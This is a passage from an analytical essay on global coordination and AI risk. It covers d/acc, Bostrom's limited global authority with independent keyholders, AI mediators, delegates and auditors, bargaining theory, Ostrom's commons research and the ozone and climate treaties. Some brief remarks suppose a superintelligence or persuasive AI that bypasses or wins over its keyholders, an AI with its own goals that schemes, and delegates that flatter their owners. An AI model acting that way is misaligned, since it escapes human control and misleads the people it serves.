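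Hanson has since written about what he calls cultural drift. In the past, thousands of separate cultures competed, and those with harmful habits tended to shrink or copy their neighbours. Today, educated people around the world share many of the same norms. If those norms change for the worse, fewer independent societies remain to show the mistake or replace those who made it. His main example is falling birth rates. If he is right, the world can become dangerously uniform without a world government, although a world government could make the problem worse.

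The value of competition depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Suppose nobody knows how to run a new kind of economy, and each attempt has a 30% chance of working. A world government that tries one plan has a 30% chance of success. If 20 countries each try a different plan, the chance that at least one works is over 99.9%, and the others can copy it. But if each attempt also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, the 20 attempts together carry a risk of about 18%. Hanson's case for competition is strongest where failures stay local and people can learn from them, and weakest where a single failure could kill everyone, as with an engineered plague.

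Part of the disagreement is about values. Carlsmith reports that Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of seeking too much control over the values that will steer the future. Alexander calls a world of competing software minds Hanson's nightmare, but concedes that Hanson doesn't call it one. Better evidence about how competition works could not settle whether such a world would be bad.

### Defence with less supervision

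Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make attacks less dangerous so that safety requires less central power. In 2023 he proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, an approach he called *d/acc* (defensive acceleration). His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He prefers tools that many people can use independently, because a central protector can itself become a danger.

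A simple disease model shows how defences could stop an outbreak without anyone having to find the person who released the virus or watch every laboratory. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If better ventilation halves transmission and masks cut the remainder by 40%, each person infects only 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. But if each infected person would otherwise infect eight others, the same measures reduce the number only to 2.4, and the disease keeps spreading.

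Bostrom also supports speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, a principle he calls *differential technological development*. He thinks it can gain time but can't solve cases where attack keeps its advantage, and he suggests that nuclear weapons may be one such case. Still, new technology made the Cold War less dangerous without a world government. Nuclear-armed submarines were hard to find, so neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's ability to retaliate. That protection may have been weaker than people believed. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the Americans could track individual Soviet submarines.

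Defence also needs some coordination. Schools may spend too little on clean air for the same reason that fish farmers buy too few filters. A national government can correct this with a subsidy, which requires far less power than monitoring every citizen. The defensive approach is least convincing against a misaligned superintelligence, which could look for weaknesses in any defence. Buterin himself treats superintelligent AI as fundamentally different from other technologies.

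### A narrow rule above dispersed power

Bostrom's argument supports a limited global authority, not a government that controls everything. The authority would need only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes where failure would devastate civilisation. Countries could therefore accept a global rule on one or two extreme dangers and keep the rest of their independence. That would be one way to look for Schmachtenberger's third attractor.

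The harder violations are for inspectors to detect, the more intrusive the rule would have to be. Nuclear weapons are relatively easy to police because their materials are so hard to produce. When Bostrom wrote, only nine states had such weapons, and no other group was believed ever to have had one. For biology, he suggests letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. A ban on bombs made from glass and batteries would forbid very little, but enforcing it would require cameras in every home.

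Rules are also hard to enforce against the strongest countries. Treaties helped keep most states from getting nuclear weapons, yet the two superpowers had built about 70,000 warheads by 1986. One possible answer, based on Bostrom's self-enforcing code, is for members to stop trading with anyone who breaks the rule.

Suppose a country would gain 4 by breaking the rule, and its foreign trade is worth 10. If members account for a share *m* of that trade, expulsion costs the country 10*m*, so the threat works when *m* is at least 0.4. If cheating is discovered only half the time, *m* has to be at least 0.8. At those odds, even a boycott by the whole world isn't enough if the gain is above 5, and a permanent lead in AI could easily be worth more than that. Members also lose trade by joining a boycott, so they need a reason to go through with it.

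Where trade is not enough, some body would need the means to compel a superpower, and that body could itself become tyrannical. Bostrom suggests *structured transparency*, in which a surveillance system works only if several independent parties give permission, and each sees only the information it needs. The same idea could limit the power of an enforcement body.

Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of being corrupt enough to approve an abuse, and a 95% chance of approving action in a real emergency. If all five must agree, the chance of abuse is only 0.001%, but the system fails in about 23% of emergencies. If any three are enough, it almost never fails in an emergency, but the chance of abuse rises to about 0.9%. So dividing authority can make Alexander's trade-off much less severe, provided the keyholders are independent. But a single ideology or a very persuasive AI might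 win over all five. A superintelligence that ran the system might also be able to act without their permission, in which case the keys would protect people only if its developers had already solved alignment.

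## The case for using AI to make coordination easier

A boycott of rule-breakers or a system of independent keyholders works only if people can find a deal, trust it and check that others keep it. Some researchers expect AI tools, which they call *coordination technology*, to make all of this much easier. If such tools arrive early enough, they could serve both strategies, because software that helps AI companies agree on a slower pace might also help countries agree on fishing limits.

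### Getting the tools before the dangers

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) calls rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk, but argues that some uses of AI would lower the risk. These include tools that help people understand their situation, such as forecasting and fact-checking tools, tools that help people coordinate, and tools that address particular dangers, for example by automating alignment research.

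Businesses will build many of these tools anyway, so outsiders can only make them arrive sooner. Forethought guesses that outside help might speed up a fashionable product by a few weeks, and one that few companies have a reason to build by years. Even a small speedup could matter if it changes the order of events. Suppose a dangerous AI ability will appear in 18 months, and a tool that helps companies agree to hold it back will appear in 20. Speeding up the tool by three months would make it available before the ability appears.

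People could speed up a tool's development by collecting examples to train it on, writing tests of how well it works, or making it easier to use. None of this needs a rival's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often does. Forethought suggested in March 2025 that about 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on speeding up such tools.

The plan depends on how AI changes the world before superintelligence arrives. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sketches three paths. In the first, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence, and coordination tools come too late to help. In the second, AI speeds up the whole economy first, which could leave society either richer and more experienced or in turmoil. In the third, "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information and make joint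 decisions before it does anything more dramatic, so people are better equipped for the later dangers.

Forethought thinks people can influence which path they get, but it is more confident that the order matters than about what the order will be. Events in 2026 give mixed evidence. Amodei's account of AI systems helping to build their successors fits the sudden path. But AI is already a major political issue, whereas on the sudden path hardly anyone would have noticed it yet.

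Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a series of articles describing tools that people could start building now. Three of these tools address different obstacles to agreement. A mediator helps a large group work out what all its members could accept, a delegate bargains for someone who has no time to, and a confidential inspector checks that the parties keep their promises.

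### A mediator that holds a simulated election

Public consultation can produce good decisions, but very slowly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and officials in the United States rewrote the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patients praised the result, but the process took 20 years. Somebody has to listen to everyone before a group can agree on a text, and a human mediator can listen to only a few people at once.

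Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is the best-known attempt to automate this job. Each member of a small group privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks a winner by treating these rankings as votes. The members then privately criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

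Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement that beat the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer (about 126 words against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

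The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. If 80% of a group agree with a proposal and 20% disagree, the group's agreement score is 60 points. The score rose by about 8 points on average after mediation, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The score didn't change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions.

But opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure itself accounts for some of the effect. The AI's clearer advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

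In a separate online citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions over three weeks. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

These results are encouraging for discussions among citizens, but they are weaker evidence about deals between rivals, because nobody in the experiment had to give anything up. Two AI developers might endorse a statement in favour of longer testing and still disagree about who should lose sales to make it happen. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a false belief may get a well-written statement of it.

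Later critics question whether the experiment measured deliberation. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) accepts the result but calls it "underdetermined", since participants ranked statements and never debated one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports another objection, that a system built to maximise agreement may hinder people's own reasoning.

Groups in the 2024 experiment had at most five people. For 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues suggest forming 100 groups of ten, then combining the groups' statements ten at a time until one remains. That would take 111 statements, each short enough to check against the ten texts it was based on. Without a method like this, people would struggle to tell whether the AI had invented opinions that nobody held. The researchers also worry that a statement meant to please 1,000 people would be too bland to be useful, and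 they say the layered method still needs testing.

Even with a perfect mediator, people would need to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to reduce this work by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could save a lot of time, but it may also lose what makes deliberation worthwhile. *The Deliberative Deficit* argues that language models start without the variety of outlooks found among citizens, don't develop it as they deliberate, and tend to drift towards a few standard views.

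### Delegates that bargain

People miss many good deals because negotiating takes time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives the example of a company with too many small suppliers to bargain with each one. Software could negotiate with all of them, though any systematic mistake would then affect every contract.

In the proposed design, each party tells an AI delegate what it wants, and the delegate asks questions when it is unsure. The delegates then communicate through a neutral mediator. The mediator can hear secrets from both sides without passing them on, so it can look for a deal that neither side would have dared to suggest. Finally, the parties decide whether to accept the resulting proposal.

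Simple forms of AI-assisted coordination already work. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic set up a week-long marketplace where Claude agents bought and sold belongings on employees' behalf. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and that the agents agreed 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* adds that no human stepped in.

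Stronger delegates got better deals. According to VPN Central, sellers with the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. Both are advantages of more than 10% on the average sale of about $22. People with the weaker model didn't clearly notice that they were doing worse. That disadvantage is tolerable for neighbours selling old bicycles, but probably not for a government negotiating an arms treaty, which might refuse to use a delegate at all unless it was sure that its rival's was no better.

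A controlled experiment suggests why delegates might help. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three. Depending on the game, players could use an AI advisor, an AI coach or a delegate that acted for them. In every version, the AI's proposals created more total value than the players' own. But people with an advisor or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions, so they traded much as they would have without it. The delegate did better because it acted on its proposals directly. Zhu and colleagues call the gain to individual players only suggestive.

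The hardest thing to build is a delegate that serves its owner's real interests. A system trained to please people may bring back a deal that feels good at first but later turns out badly. Bargaining skill also doesn't guarantee better deals for everyone. In the experiment by Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, training both sides for profit left them with less in total. High-stakes negotiations would also need much better security than we have now, since anyone who broke into the mediator would learn both sides' secrets.

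### Why some good deals still fail

An AI delegate can save time, but it can't remove every reason to bluff. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and neither can be sure beforehand that a worthwhile trade exists, no voluntary method of bargaining can secure every worthwhile trade unless an outsider puts in money. This limit applies with or without AI.

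In the standard example, a seller owns an item that a buyer might want. Its value to each of them is independent and equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. They should trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. But both have a reason to misstate how much it is worth to them, because the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one.

Suppose a buyer and a seller submit sealed offers and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. If both bargain as well as they can, one stable outcome is for the buyer to offer two-thirds of what the item is worth to him plus $8.33, and for the seller to ask for two-thirds of what it is worth to her plus $25.

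| Worth to buyer | Worth to seller | Buyer offers | Seller asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $20 | $68.33 | $38.33 | They trade and gain $70 between them |
| $80 | $50 | $61.67 | $58.33 | They trade and gain $30 between them |
| $60 | $40 | $48.33 | $51.67 | No deal, and they lose a gain of $20 |

They trade only if the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. To find the cost of this, let *d* be the difference between the two values, measured in hundreds of dollars. Positive differences have a probability density of 1 − *d*, so trading whenever *d* is above 0 would produce an average gain of

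∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6, or about $16.67.

Starting the integral at *d* = 1/4 instead gives 9/64, or about $14.06. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary, self-financing scheme does better in this example. So the best such scheme captures about 84% of the available gains. It misses the least valuable 44% of worthwhile trades.

An outsider could charge the buyer only what the seller says the item is worth, and pay the seller what the buyer says it is worth. Neither could then get a better price by lying, but the outsider would have to cover the difference every time. This would cost $16.67 on average, which is as much as the trades are worth.

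The sketch of AI negotiation acknowledges that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and a reader asked for details. As he understood the theorems, some loss is unavoidable, so a designer might as well reward honesty and accept the loss. In the example above, a mediator could ask for the true values and set prices so that both sides did best by being honest, but it would have to refuse every deal worth less than $25, even when it knew the deal was good.

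One author replied that the theorem assumes perfectly rational bargainers, while real people might not be able to work out when a lie would help them. He admitted that this might not be enough. Another suggested relying on reputation, repeated dealings, and negotiations over more issues or among more parties. More issues can help because someone who claims to care very little about all of them is hard to believe. He also mentioned a claim that the losses are small in practice. The reader looked at the paper behind this claim and was unconvinced, because it allowed each side only a few possible valuations, while real people can have any number of them.

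The theorem leaves room for agreement in the AI race, because it applies only when the parties don't know whether a worthwhile deal exists. If everyone knew that the item was worth at least $60 to the buyer and at most $40 to the seller, they could always trade at a fixed price of $50. Similarly, two developers who both clearly preferred a three-month delay to a race could agree on three months. Private information becomes a problem when they bargain over who should delay longer, or when one of them may secretly prefer to race.

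### Inspectors that keep secrets

Parties may also reject a deal they both like because neither can check that the other is keeping it. Inspection would solve this, but a company that opens its files to a rival's inspector may give away secrets its business depends on.

An AI auditor might be able to check a company's claim without revealing its secrets to a competitor. Suppose Anthropic wanted to prove to OpenAI that it had not started training its next model before January 2027. The two companies would jointly hire the auditor and agree on exactly what it should find out. It would read Anthropic's records and ask for anything that seemed to be missing. It would then tell both companies its answer and how good its access had been, without revealing anything about the model to OpenAI. Afterward, the auditor's operator would delete Anthropic's data.

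The auditor would help with hidden actions in the repeated game. Two developers who each value the next round 0.6 times as much as the current one could sustain a bargain if the auditor caught breaches promptly, but not if a breach stayed hidden for an extra round.

Existing AI systems can already search large collections of documents for inconsistencies. The tool's proposed first uses are financial audits and checks that a supplier's goods come from ethical sources. Verifying a deal between AI companies would require far greater reliability. If an auditor wrongly reports a breach in 5% of inspections, there is a 64% chance of at least one false accusation in 20 inspections, and any false accusation could set off a race. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 2%. Both companies would also need proof that the auditor's computer was running the agreed program and couldn't leak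 what it read. Agreements between governments are even harder to verify.

Critics of the proposal also asked how an auditor could trust company records when AI can produce convincing false ones. One co-author replied that the auditor should explore for itself, perhaps with robots and cameras, since faking a whole consistent world is much harder than faking a document. The questioner pointed out that many disputes depend on interpretation, such as whether an unusual series of actions was a way around the rules. The co-author agreed that such cases weren't the tool's main purpose. An auditor is better suited to checking whether training has begun than to judging whether a company has been "responsible".

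### Cartels and coup plotters

Any tool that helps people agree can also help them agree to do harm. Members of a price-fixing cartel have trouble trusting one another because each can win customers with a secret discount. A confidential auditor would solve this problem for them too. Coup plotters could use similar tools to find allies without exposing themselves to informers. Forethought also warns that tools for making binding commitments might lead rivals to race to make the first credible threat.

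A sympathetic critic of the programme fears that AI will help small groups collude before it helps everyone coordinate. Tools that get better with more computing power favour whoever can pay for it. So people who worry about a small group seizing power can't assume that easier coordination will make that less likely.

The sketches describe this danger as serious, but argue that the benefits are also very large and that better tools would help the rest of society organise against cartels and coups. They also say that people will probably develop the technology anyway, so careful early work could influence which versions come first and who can use them. That is why they support "defence-favoured" coordination technology rather than every kind. In their view, open tools, such as a mediator whose proceedings everyone can see, carry little risk, while secret ones need much more care. They leave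 open which versions, if any, are clearly good.

The earlier arithmetic about large groups gives their reply some support. Suppose better tools raise each party's chance of keeping a deal from 95% to 99%. The chance that the whole deal holds then rises from about 90% to 98% for two parties, and from about 60% to 90% for ten. The larger group gains far more, but only if both groups have the tools. If only the pair has them, it pulls further ahead of everyone who might want to stop it.

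Even with good intentions, mediators, delegates and auditors that all relied on the same AI model would share its blind spots, and anyone who could manipulate that model could influence many deals at once. One author suggests running older, cheaper models alongside the newest ones and investigating whenever they disagree. He thinks many of the tools will need to be only slightly more capable than today's systems, which would leave an AI system with its own goals less room to scheme.

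### Would competitors use them?

Many businesses will pay for faster negotiation and cheaper ways to settle disputes, so those tools should spread without much help. Governments feel less commercial pressure and may adopt them late, even though they could matter most in diplomacy. Confidential monitoring is harder to fund because it needs a large upfront investment and its benefits are spread widely. The sketches therefore suggest a bigger role for charities and governments there.

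Ordinary citizens may hesitate too. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that some groups are much less willing than others to accept AI mediation. If those groups stay away, the agreement will include only the people who least needed persuading.

Honest delegates could also put their early users at a disadvantage. One reader imagined a delegate that can't lie negotiating with a human who can. The human exaggerates, holds back information and later goes back on the deal, so nobody wants to be the first to use an honest delegate. One author replied that delegates could still keep secrets. They could also earn a reputation for honesty that few individuals can match, because a delegate used by thousands of people builds a long record that others can check. This answer works better for everyday trade than for a one-off treaty, where there may be no earlier deals to judge from.

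In a race between AI companies, whether a developer accepts an inspector depends on the payoffs. A developer that would rather both companies be careful than both rush has good reason to let an inspector in, as long as its rival does too. But a developer that thinks rushing would probably give it a permanent lead would refuse even perfect monitoring.

Some opponents also understand each other well and still want incompatible things. The sympathetic critic mentions people who would accept a serious risk to everyone for a chance at living much longer, and others who would rather see the world destroyed than see an enemy country win. A supporter of the tools answers that most partisans act out of fear and loyalty and would accept some compromises under better conditions, but agrees that a few never will. An agreement would have to restrain those people or work without them, and a mediator can't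 achieve either.

It may soon be possible to test how willing AI companies are to coordinate. If, as Zvi writes, they limit outside evaluators' access partly to protect their intellectual property, an auditor that could keep secrets would remove that reason. If they then opened their records, that would mean the need for secrecy had been the obstacle, and better tools could remove similar ones. If they still refused, they probably wanted to stay free to race.

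## Whether the ability to coordinate can be raised on purpose, and how fast

AI mediators and auditors are too new to show whether people can deliberately get better at coordinating, so the evidence comes from villages that manage shared water and forests, laboratory games about avoiding a disaster, and environmental treaties. People who want to fix coordination first need this evidence to show both that improvement is possible and that it can happen fast, since an ability that takes 40 years to build won't help with a danger that arrives in ten.

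### Villages that look after what they share

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University collected cases in which people who shared a forest or a fishery had managed it themselves, sometimes for centuries. Until the 1980s, many scholars believed that the users would ruin such a resource unless a government took it over or divided it into private property. The users' rules differed from place to place, but in 1990 Ostrom proposed eight *design principles* that the long-lasting arrangements seemed to have in common.

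One principle is that someone monitors the users, which needn't cost much. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section of land at a time. This saves water and lets everyone see who is taking it, so the farmers can catch cheats without hiring an inspector.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies relevant to the principles and coded 77 cases from them. It split each of three principles in two, which makes eleven conditions. The table shows how many cases succeeded with and without each condition. The totals vary because few cases had information on every condition.

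| Condition | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to what users put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
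| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Governments let users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups nested within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The strongest result is for monitors who answer to the people using the resource. In one forest in Nepal, households paid and supervised the guards. In another, local authorities paid them, and villagers had no say in the guards' work. By the end of the study, people were starting to take too much timber from the second forest.

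The table doesn't prove that a failing village could save its forest by adopting the principles. A village where people already trust one another may find it easier both to appoint honest monitors and to protect its trees. The condition of a forest can also affect whether a village appoints monitors. Among 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, and the researchers concluded that villagers hired guards because the forests were in trouble.

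Outsiders who try to create such arrangements have a mixed record. One Nepalese municipality banned all harvesting in a forest where villagers had always gathered fallen twigs and leaf litter. Few obeyed, and the forest came under heavy pressure. In West Africa in the 1990s, projects to give rural communities control of their resources failed partly because the organisers ignored the institutions already there. So people can build their own ability to coordinate, but outsiders find it hard to do this for them.

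### From villages to rival states

Villagers usually depend on one another for much more than water. A farmer who steals water may need his neighbour's help at harvest. Two critics of Ostrom argued that her successful cases all involved people who were vulnerable to one another, and that this explained why they could follow the principles at all. Governments depend on one another too, through trade for example, but a great power can often anger the others without suffering much for it.

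Many villages can also turn to a higher authority. Irrigation communities in northern New Mexico still share water under agreements that local courts reached more than a century ago. The United States and China have no such court. A forest changes slowly enough for villagers to correct a bad rule after a poor year, but AI developers might have to rewrite their rules every few months and might not survive a serious mistake.

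*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that the lessons still apply globally, because many local and global problems are alike in substance and have the same underlying logic. *Design Principles for Global Commons* finds that the principles carry over to a considerable extent, but need changes before they fit global resources or the risks of emerging technologies. Ostrom herself was cautious. *Revisiting the Commons*, which she wrote with Burger and colleagues, counts resources that depend on international cooperation among the hardest cases, and her *Challenge of Common Pool Resources* (2008) says that good governance has proved harder to establish globally than locally.

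The review can't settle the matter because it covered only community-managed resources. Cox and colleagues think it plausible that fair sharing of costs and quick ways to settle disputes would also help at higher levels. The finding about monitors may also be useful for AI. An evaluator embedded in an AI company has a job similar to a forest guard's, and the evidence from villages suggests that evaluators should answer to the people a breach would harm, not to the company.

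### Disasters with an unknown threshold

Laboratory games are a harder test because the players lack the shared history that helps villagers. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 students into groups of ten and gave each group a disaster to avoid.

Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. But if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. The students first made nonbinding announcements of how much they intended to buy, and then chose how much to buy.

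Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. The others knew only that it lay within a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely, and learned the exact number after buying.

| Threshold | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
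| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the six other groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the third and fourth rows, every group suffered the disaster. In the last row, one group reduced its risk by 7%.

Theory predicts a sudden collapse of this kind. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the buyer. Buying it pays only if

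15/*R* ≥ 0.95, that is, if *R* is at most about 15.8.

With a range of 10, the chip is worth €1.50 to its buyer, so a selfish player buys it as long as the others do their share. If the range widens to 20, the chip is worth only 75 cents to its buyer and a selfish player stops buying, even though it would still be worth €7.50 to the group as a whole. The added uncertainty therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, earlier research found no such effect from uncertainty about the severity of the disaster.

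Other experiments support the main result, though the collapse isn't always as complete. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015), every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and uncertainty generally made success less likely. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people in Australia played in groups of six over ten rounds, which gave them time to watch one another. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of whatever was left if the group paid in too little.

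Groups that knew they needed $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the disaster, compared with 42% for groups that knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–$156 didn't help, but narrowing it to $108–$132 raised the chance to 61%. With only ten groups in each condition, that improvement could be due to luck. Only two of the ten groups given the $108–$132 range paid in the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this was just $22 each.

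Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before an alignment failure becomes catastrophic, or how much testing would prevent one. The experiments suggest that under this uncertainty, fear of a shared disaster won't restrain competitors, even if they all take the danger seriously. Research that locates the threshold more precisely could help, but a small improvement might not change how they behave. Cutting the students' range from 20 chips to 18, for example, would have left them above the dividing line, but cutting it to 15 would not have.

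The size of the possible loss gives some reason for hope. By the same formula, cooperation could survive a range as wide as 100 chips if each student stood to lose €95 instead of €15, and extinction is a far greater loss. But AI developers also stand to gain far more by rushing than a student gains by keeping a euro, and they disagree about whether a threshold exists. The students also had no way to punish anyone who broke a pledge, whereas a treaty can include penalties.

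### Montreal and Kyoto

Two environmental treaties show how much a treaty's design can matter. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments responded with the Montreal Protocol. The first warning about carbon dioxide is harder to date, but by 1979 a report for the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling its concentration would warm the planet by about 3°C. The Kyoto Protocol was the first treaty to set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions.

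| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific warning | 1974 | 1979 |
| Agreement | 1987 | 1997 |
| In force | 1989 | 2005 |
| Measurable effect | Ozone-destroying chlorine in the lower atmosphere was falling by the mid-1990s | Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012 |

The successful treaty took 13 years to agree and about 20 to have a measurable effect on the air. In 2016, 42 years after the warning, scientists reported the first clear signs that the ozone layer over Antarctica was healing. Kyoto took 18 years to agree. Emissions might have risen even faster without it, but it didn't come close to stopping the increase.

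Governments had an easier task in Montreal. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they expected to sell replacements. American officials also calculated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to the United States even if it acted alone. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly every part of a modern economy, and in 1997 most of the fuel that produces it had no cheap replacement.

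The treaties also treated outsiders differently. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing customers and suppliers. From 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the phase-out. Kyoto had no trade penalties. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall later, plus 30%, but it could avoid this by withdrawing. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and the United States never ratified the treaty. China and other developing countries had no binding targets.

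Hurlstone and colleagues describe the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade as a way of turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A penalty of more than 2 for rushing alone would do the same for the two AI developers. But the penalty works only if others have already joined and will impose it. The protocol therefore took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so that its members would form a market few outsiders would be willing to lose.

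We can't tell from two treaties how much of the difference came from trade measures and how much from cheap substitutes. A few companies make the most advanced AI systems, as a few made CFCs. But demand for AI, like demand for fossil fuels, comes from much of the economy, and there is no harmless substitute for being first to superintelligence. A well-designed AI treaty might therefore help, though less quickly and completely than the Montreal Protocol did.

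### Does success spread?

Success with ozone does not seem to have made governments better at coordinating in general, since they did not repeat it with Kyoto. Negotiators copied the ozone procedure, starting with a framework convention that set general aims and later adding a protocol with binding limits. But they left out the trade restrictions, and the procedure was not enough without them.

The Montreal Protocol became much more capable within its own field. Its first version only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, but later amendments phased them out, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. In 2016 the members agreed to also cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the planet. This extended the treaty to a second problem, 29 years after the first agreement, with many of the same chemical companies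 and officials involved.

A study of water management in Nkayi, a district of western Zimbabwe, gives some evidence of wider spillover from one joint activity to others. The village that seemed most successful at sharing water also stood out for its other joint activities, its farming and its cheerful social occasions. We would expect this if people had a general ability to coordinate, but strong families and old friendships could explain all of it. The study doesn't show that sharing water made the villagers better at anything else.

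Success can also spread when people use a strong institution in one area to enforce a deal in another. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest linking trade agreements to climate policy and charging tariffs on goods from countries that do too little to reduce emissions. This can work without anyone becoming more cooperative by nature, but only if countries value the trading system enough to fear losing it. If the countries facing tariffs retaliate, that system is put at some risk.

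Overall, there is only weak evidence that success in coordinating on one problem makes it easier to coordinate on others, which is a problem for the view that we should fix coordination failures in general first. If successes mostly don't carry over, people who want a deal on AI would do better to work on that deal than to practise on problems such as overfishing.

### The hope of a coordination takeoff

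Some people think the historical record is a poor guide because hardly anyone has tried to improve coordination directly. *Don't sleep on Coordination Takeoffs*, a forum essay, argues that the American military absorbed game theory in the 1950s much as Wall Street absorbed economics, and that almost none of the experts in either subject spent even an hour a week looking for practical ways to solve humanity's coordination problems. A few inventions as useful as prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, might be enough to set off rapid improvement. The essay guesses that fewer than 500 people are ready to think seriously about this, and that their number could grow surprisingly fast.

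A commenter on another post, *coordination explosion before intelligence explosion*, makes a similar claim after three years of research, calling the subject uncharted and full of easy gains. But he won't discuss the details in public, so readers can't check the claim.

Readers of the essay were divided. One agreed that academics had done relatively little work on coordination, but thought coordination itself had improved only slowly and sporadically through history. Another pointed out that development economists have tried very hard to make the world better and found it difficult. When a reader asked for examples of easy gains, the author named prediction markets, user-written notes on misleading Twitter (now X) posts, and ways to train people to think better. One reader proposed an app that would help people negotiate fair contracts.

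Another reader objected that prediction markets won't get anyone out of a bad equilibrium, and the objection applies to most of the proposals. If two developers learn from a market that racing carries a 20% chance of disaster, each may still do better by racing. Better forecasts help mainly when they narrow the uncertainty enough to change the players' incentives, as in the experiment with the chips.

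The claim of neglect is only partly true. Researchers produced those 91 studies, which cover only one part of the subject, within about 20 years of Ostrom's book. Lack of knowledge also wasn't the main obstacle. In 2008, 18 years after publishing her principles, Ostrom still described the results for the world's shared resources as mixed. The Maine lobster fishery was one of a few exceptions that were in better condition than a decade or two before.

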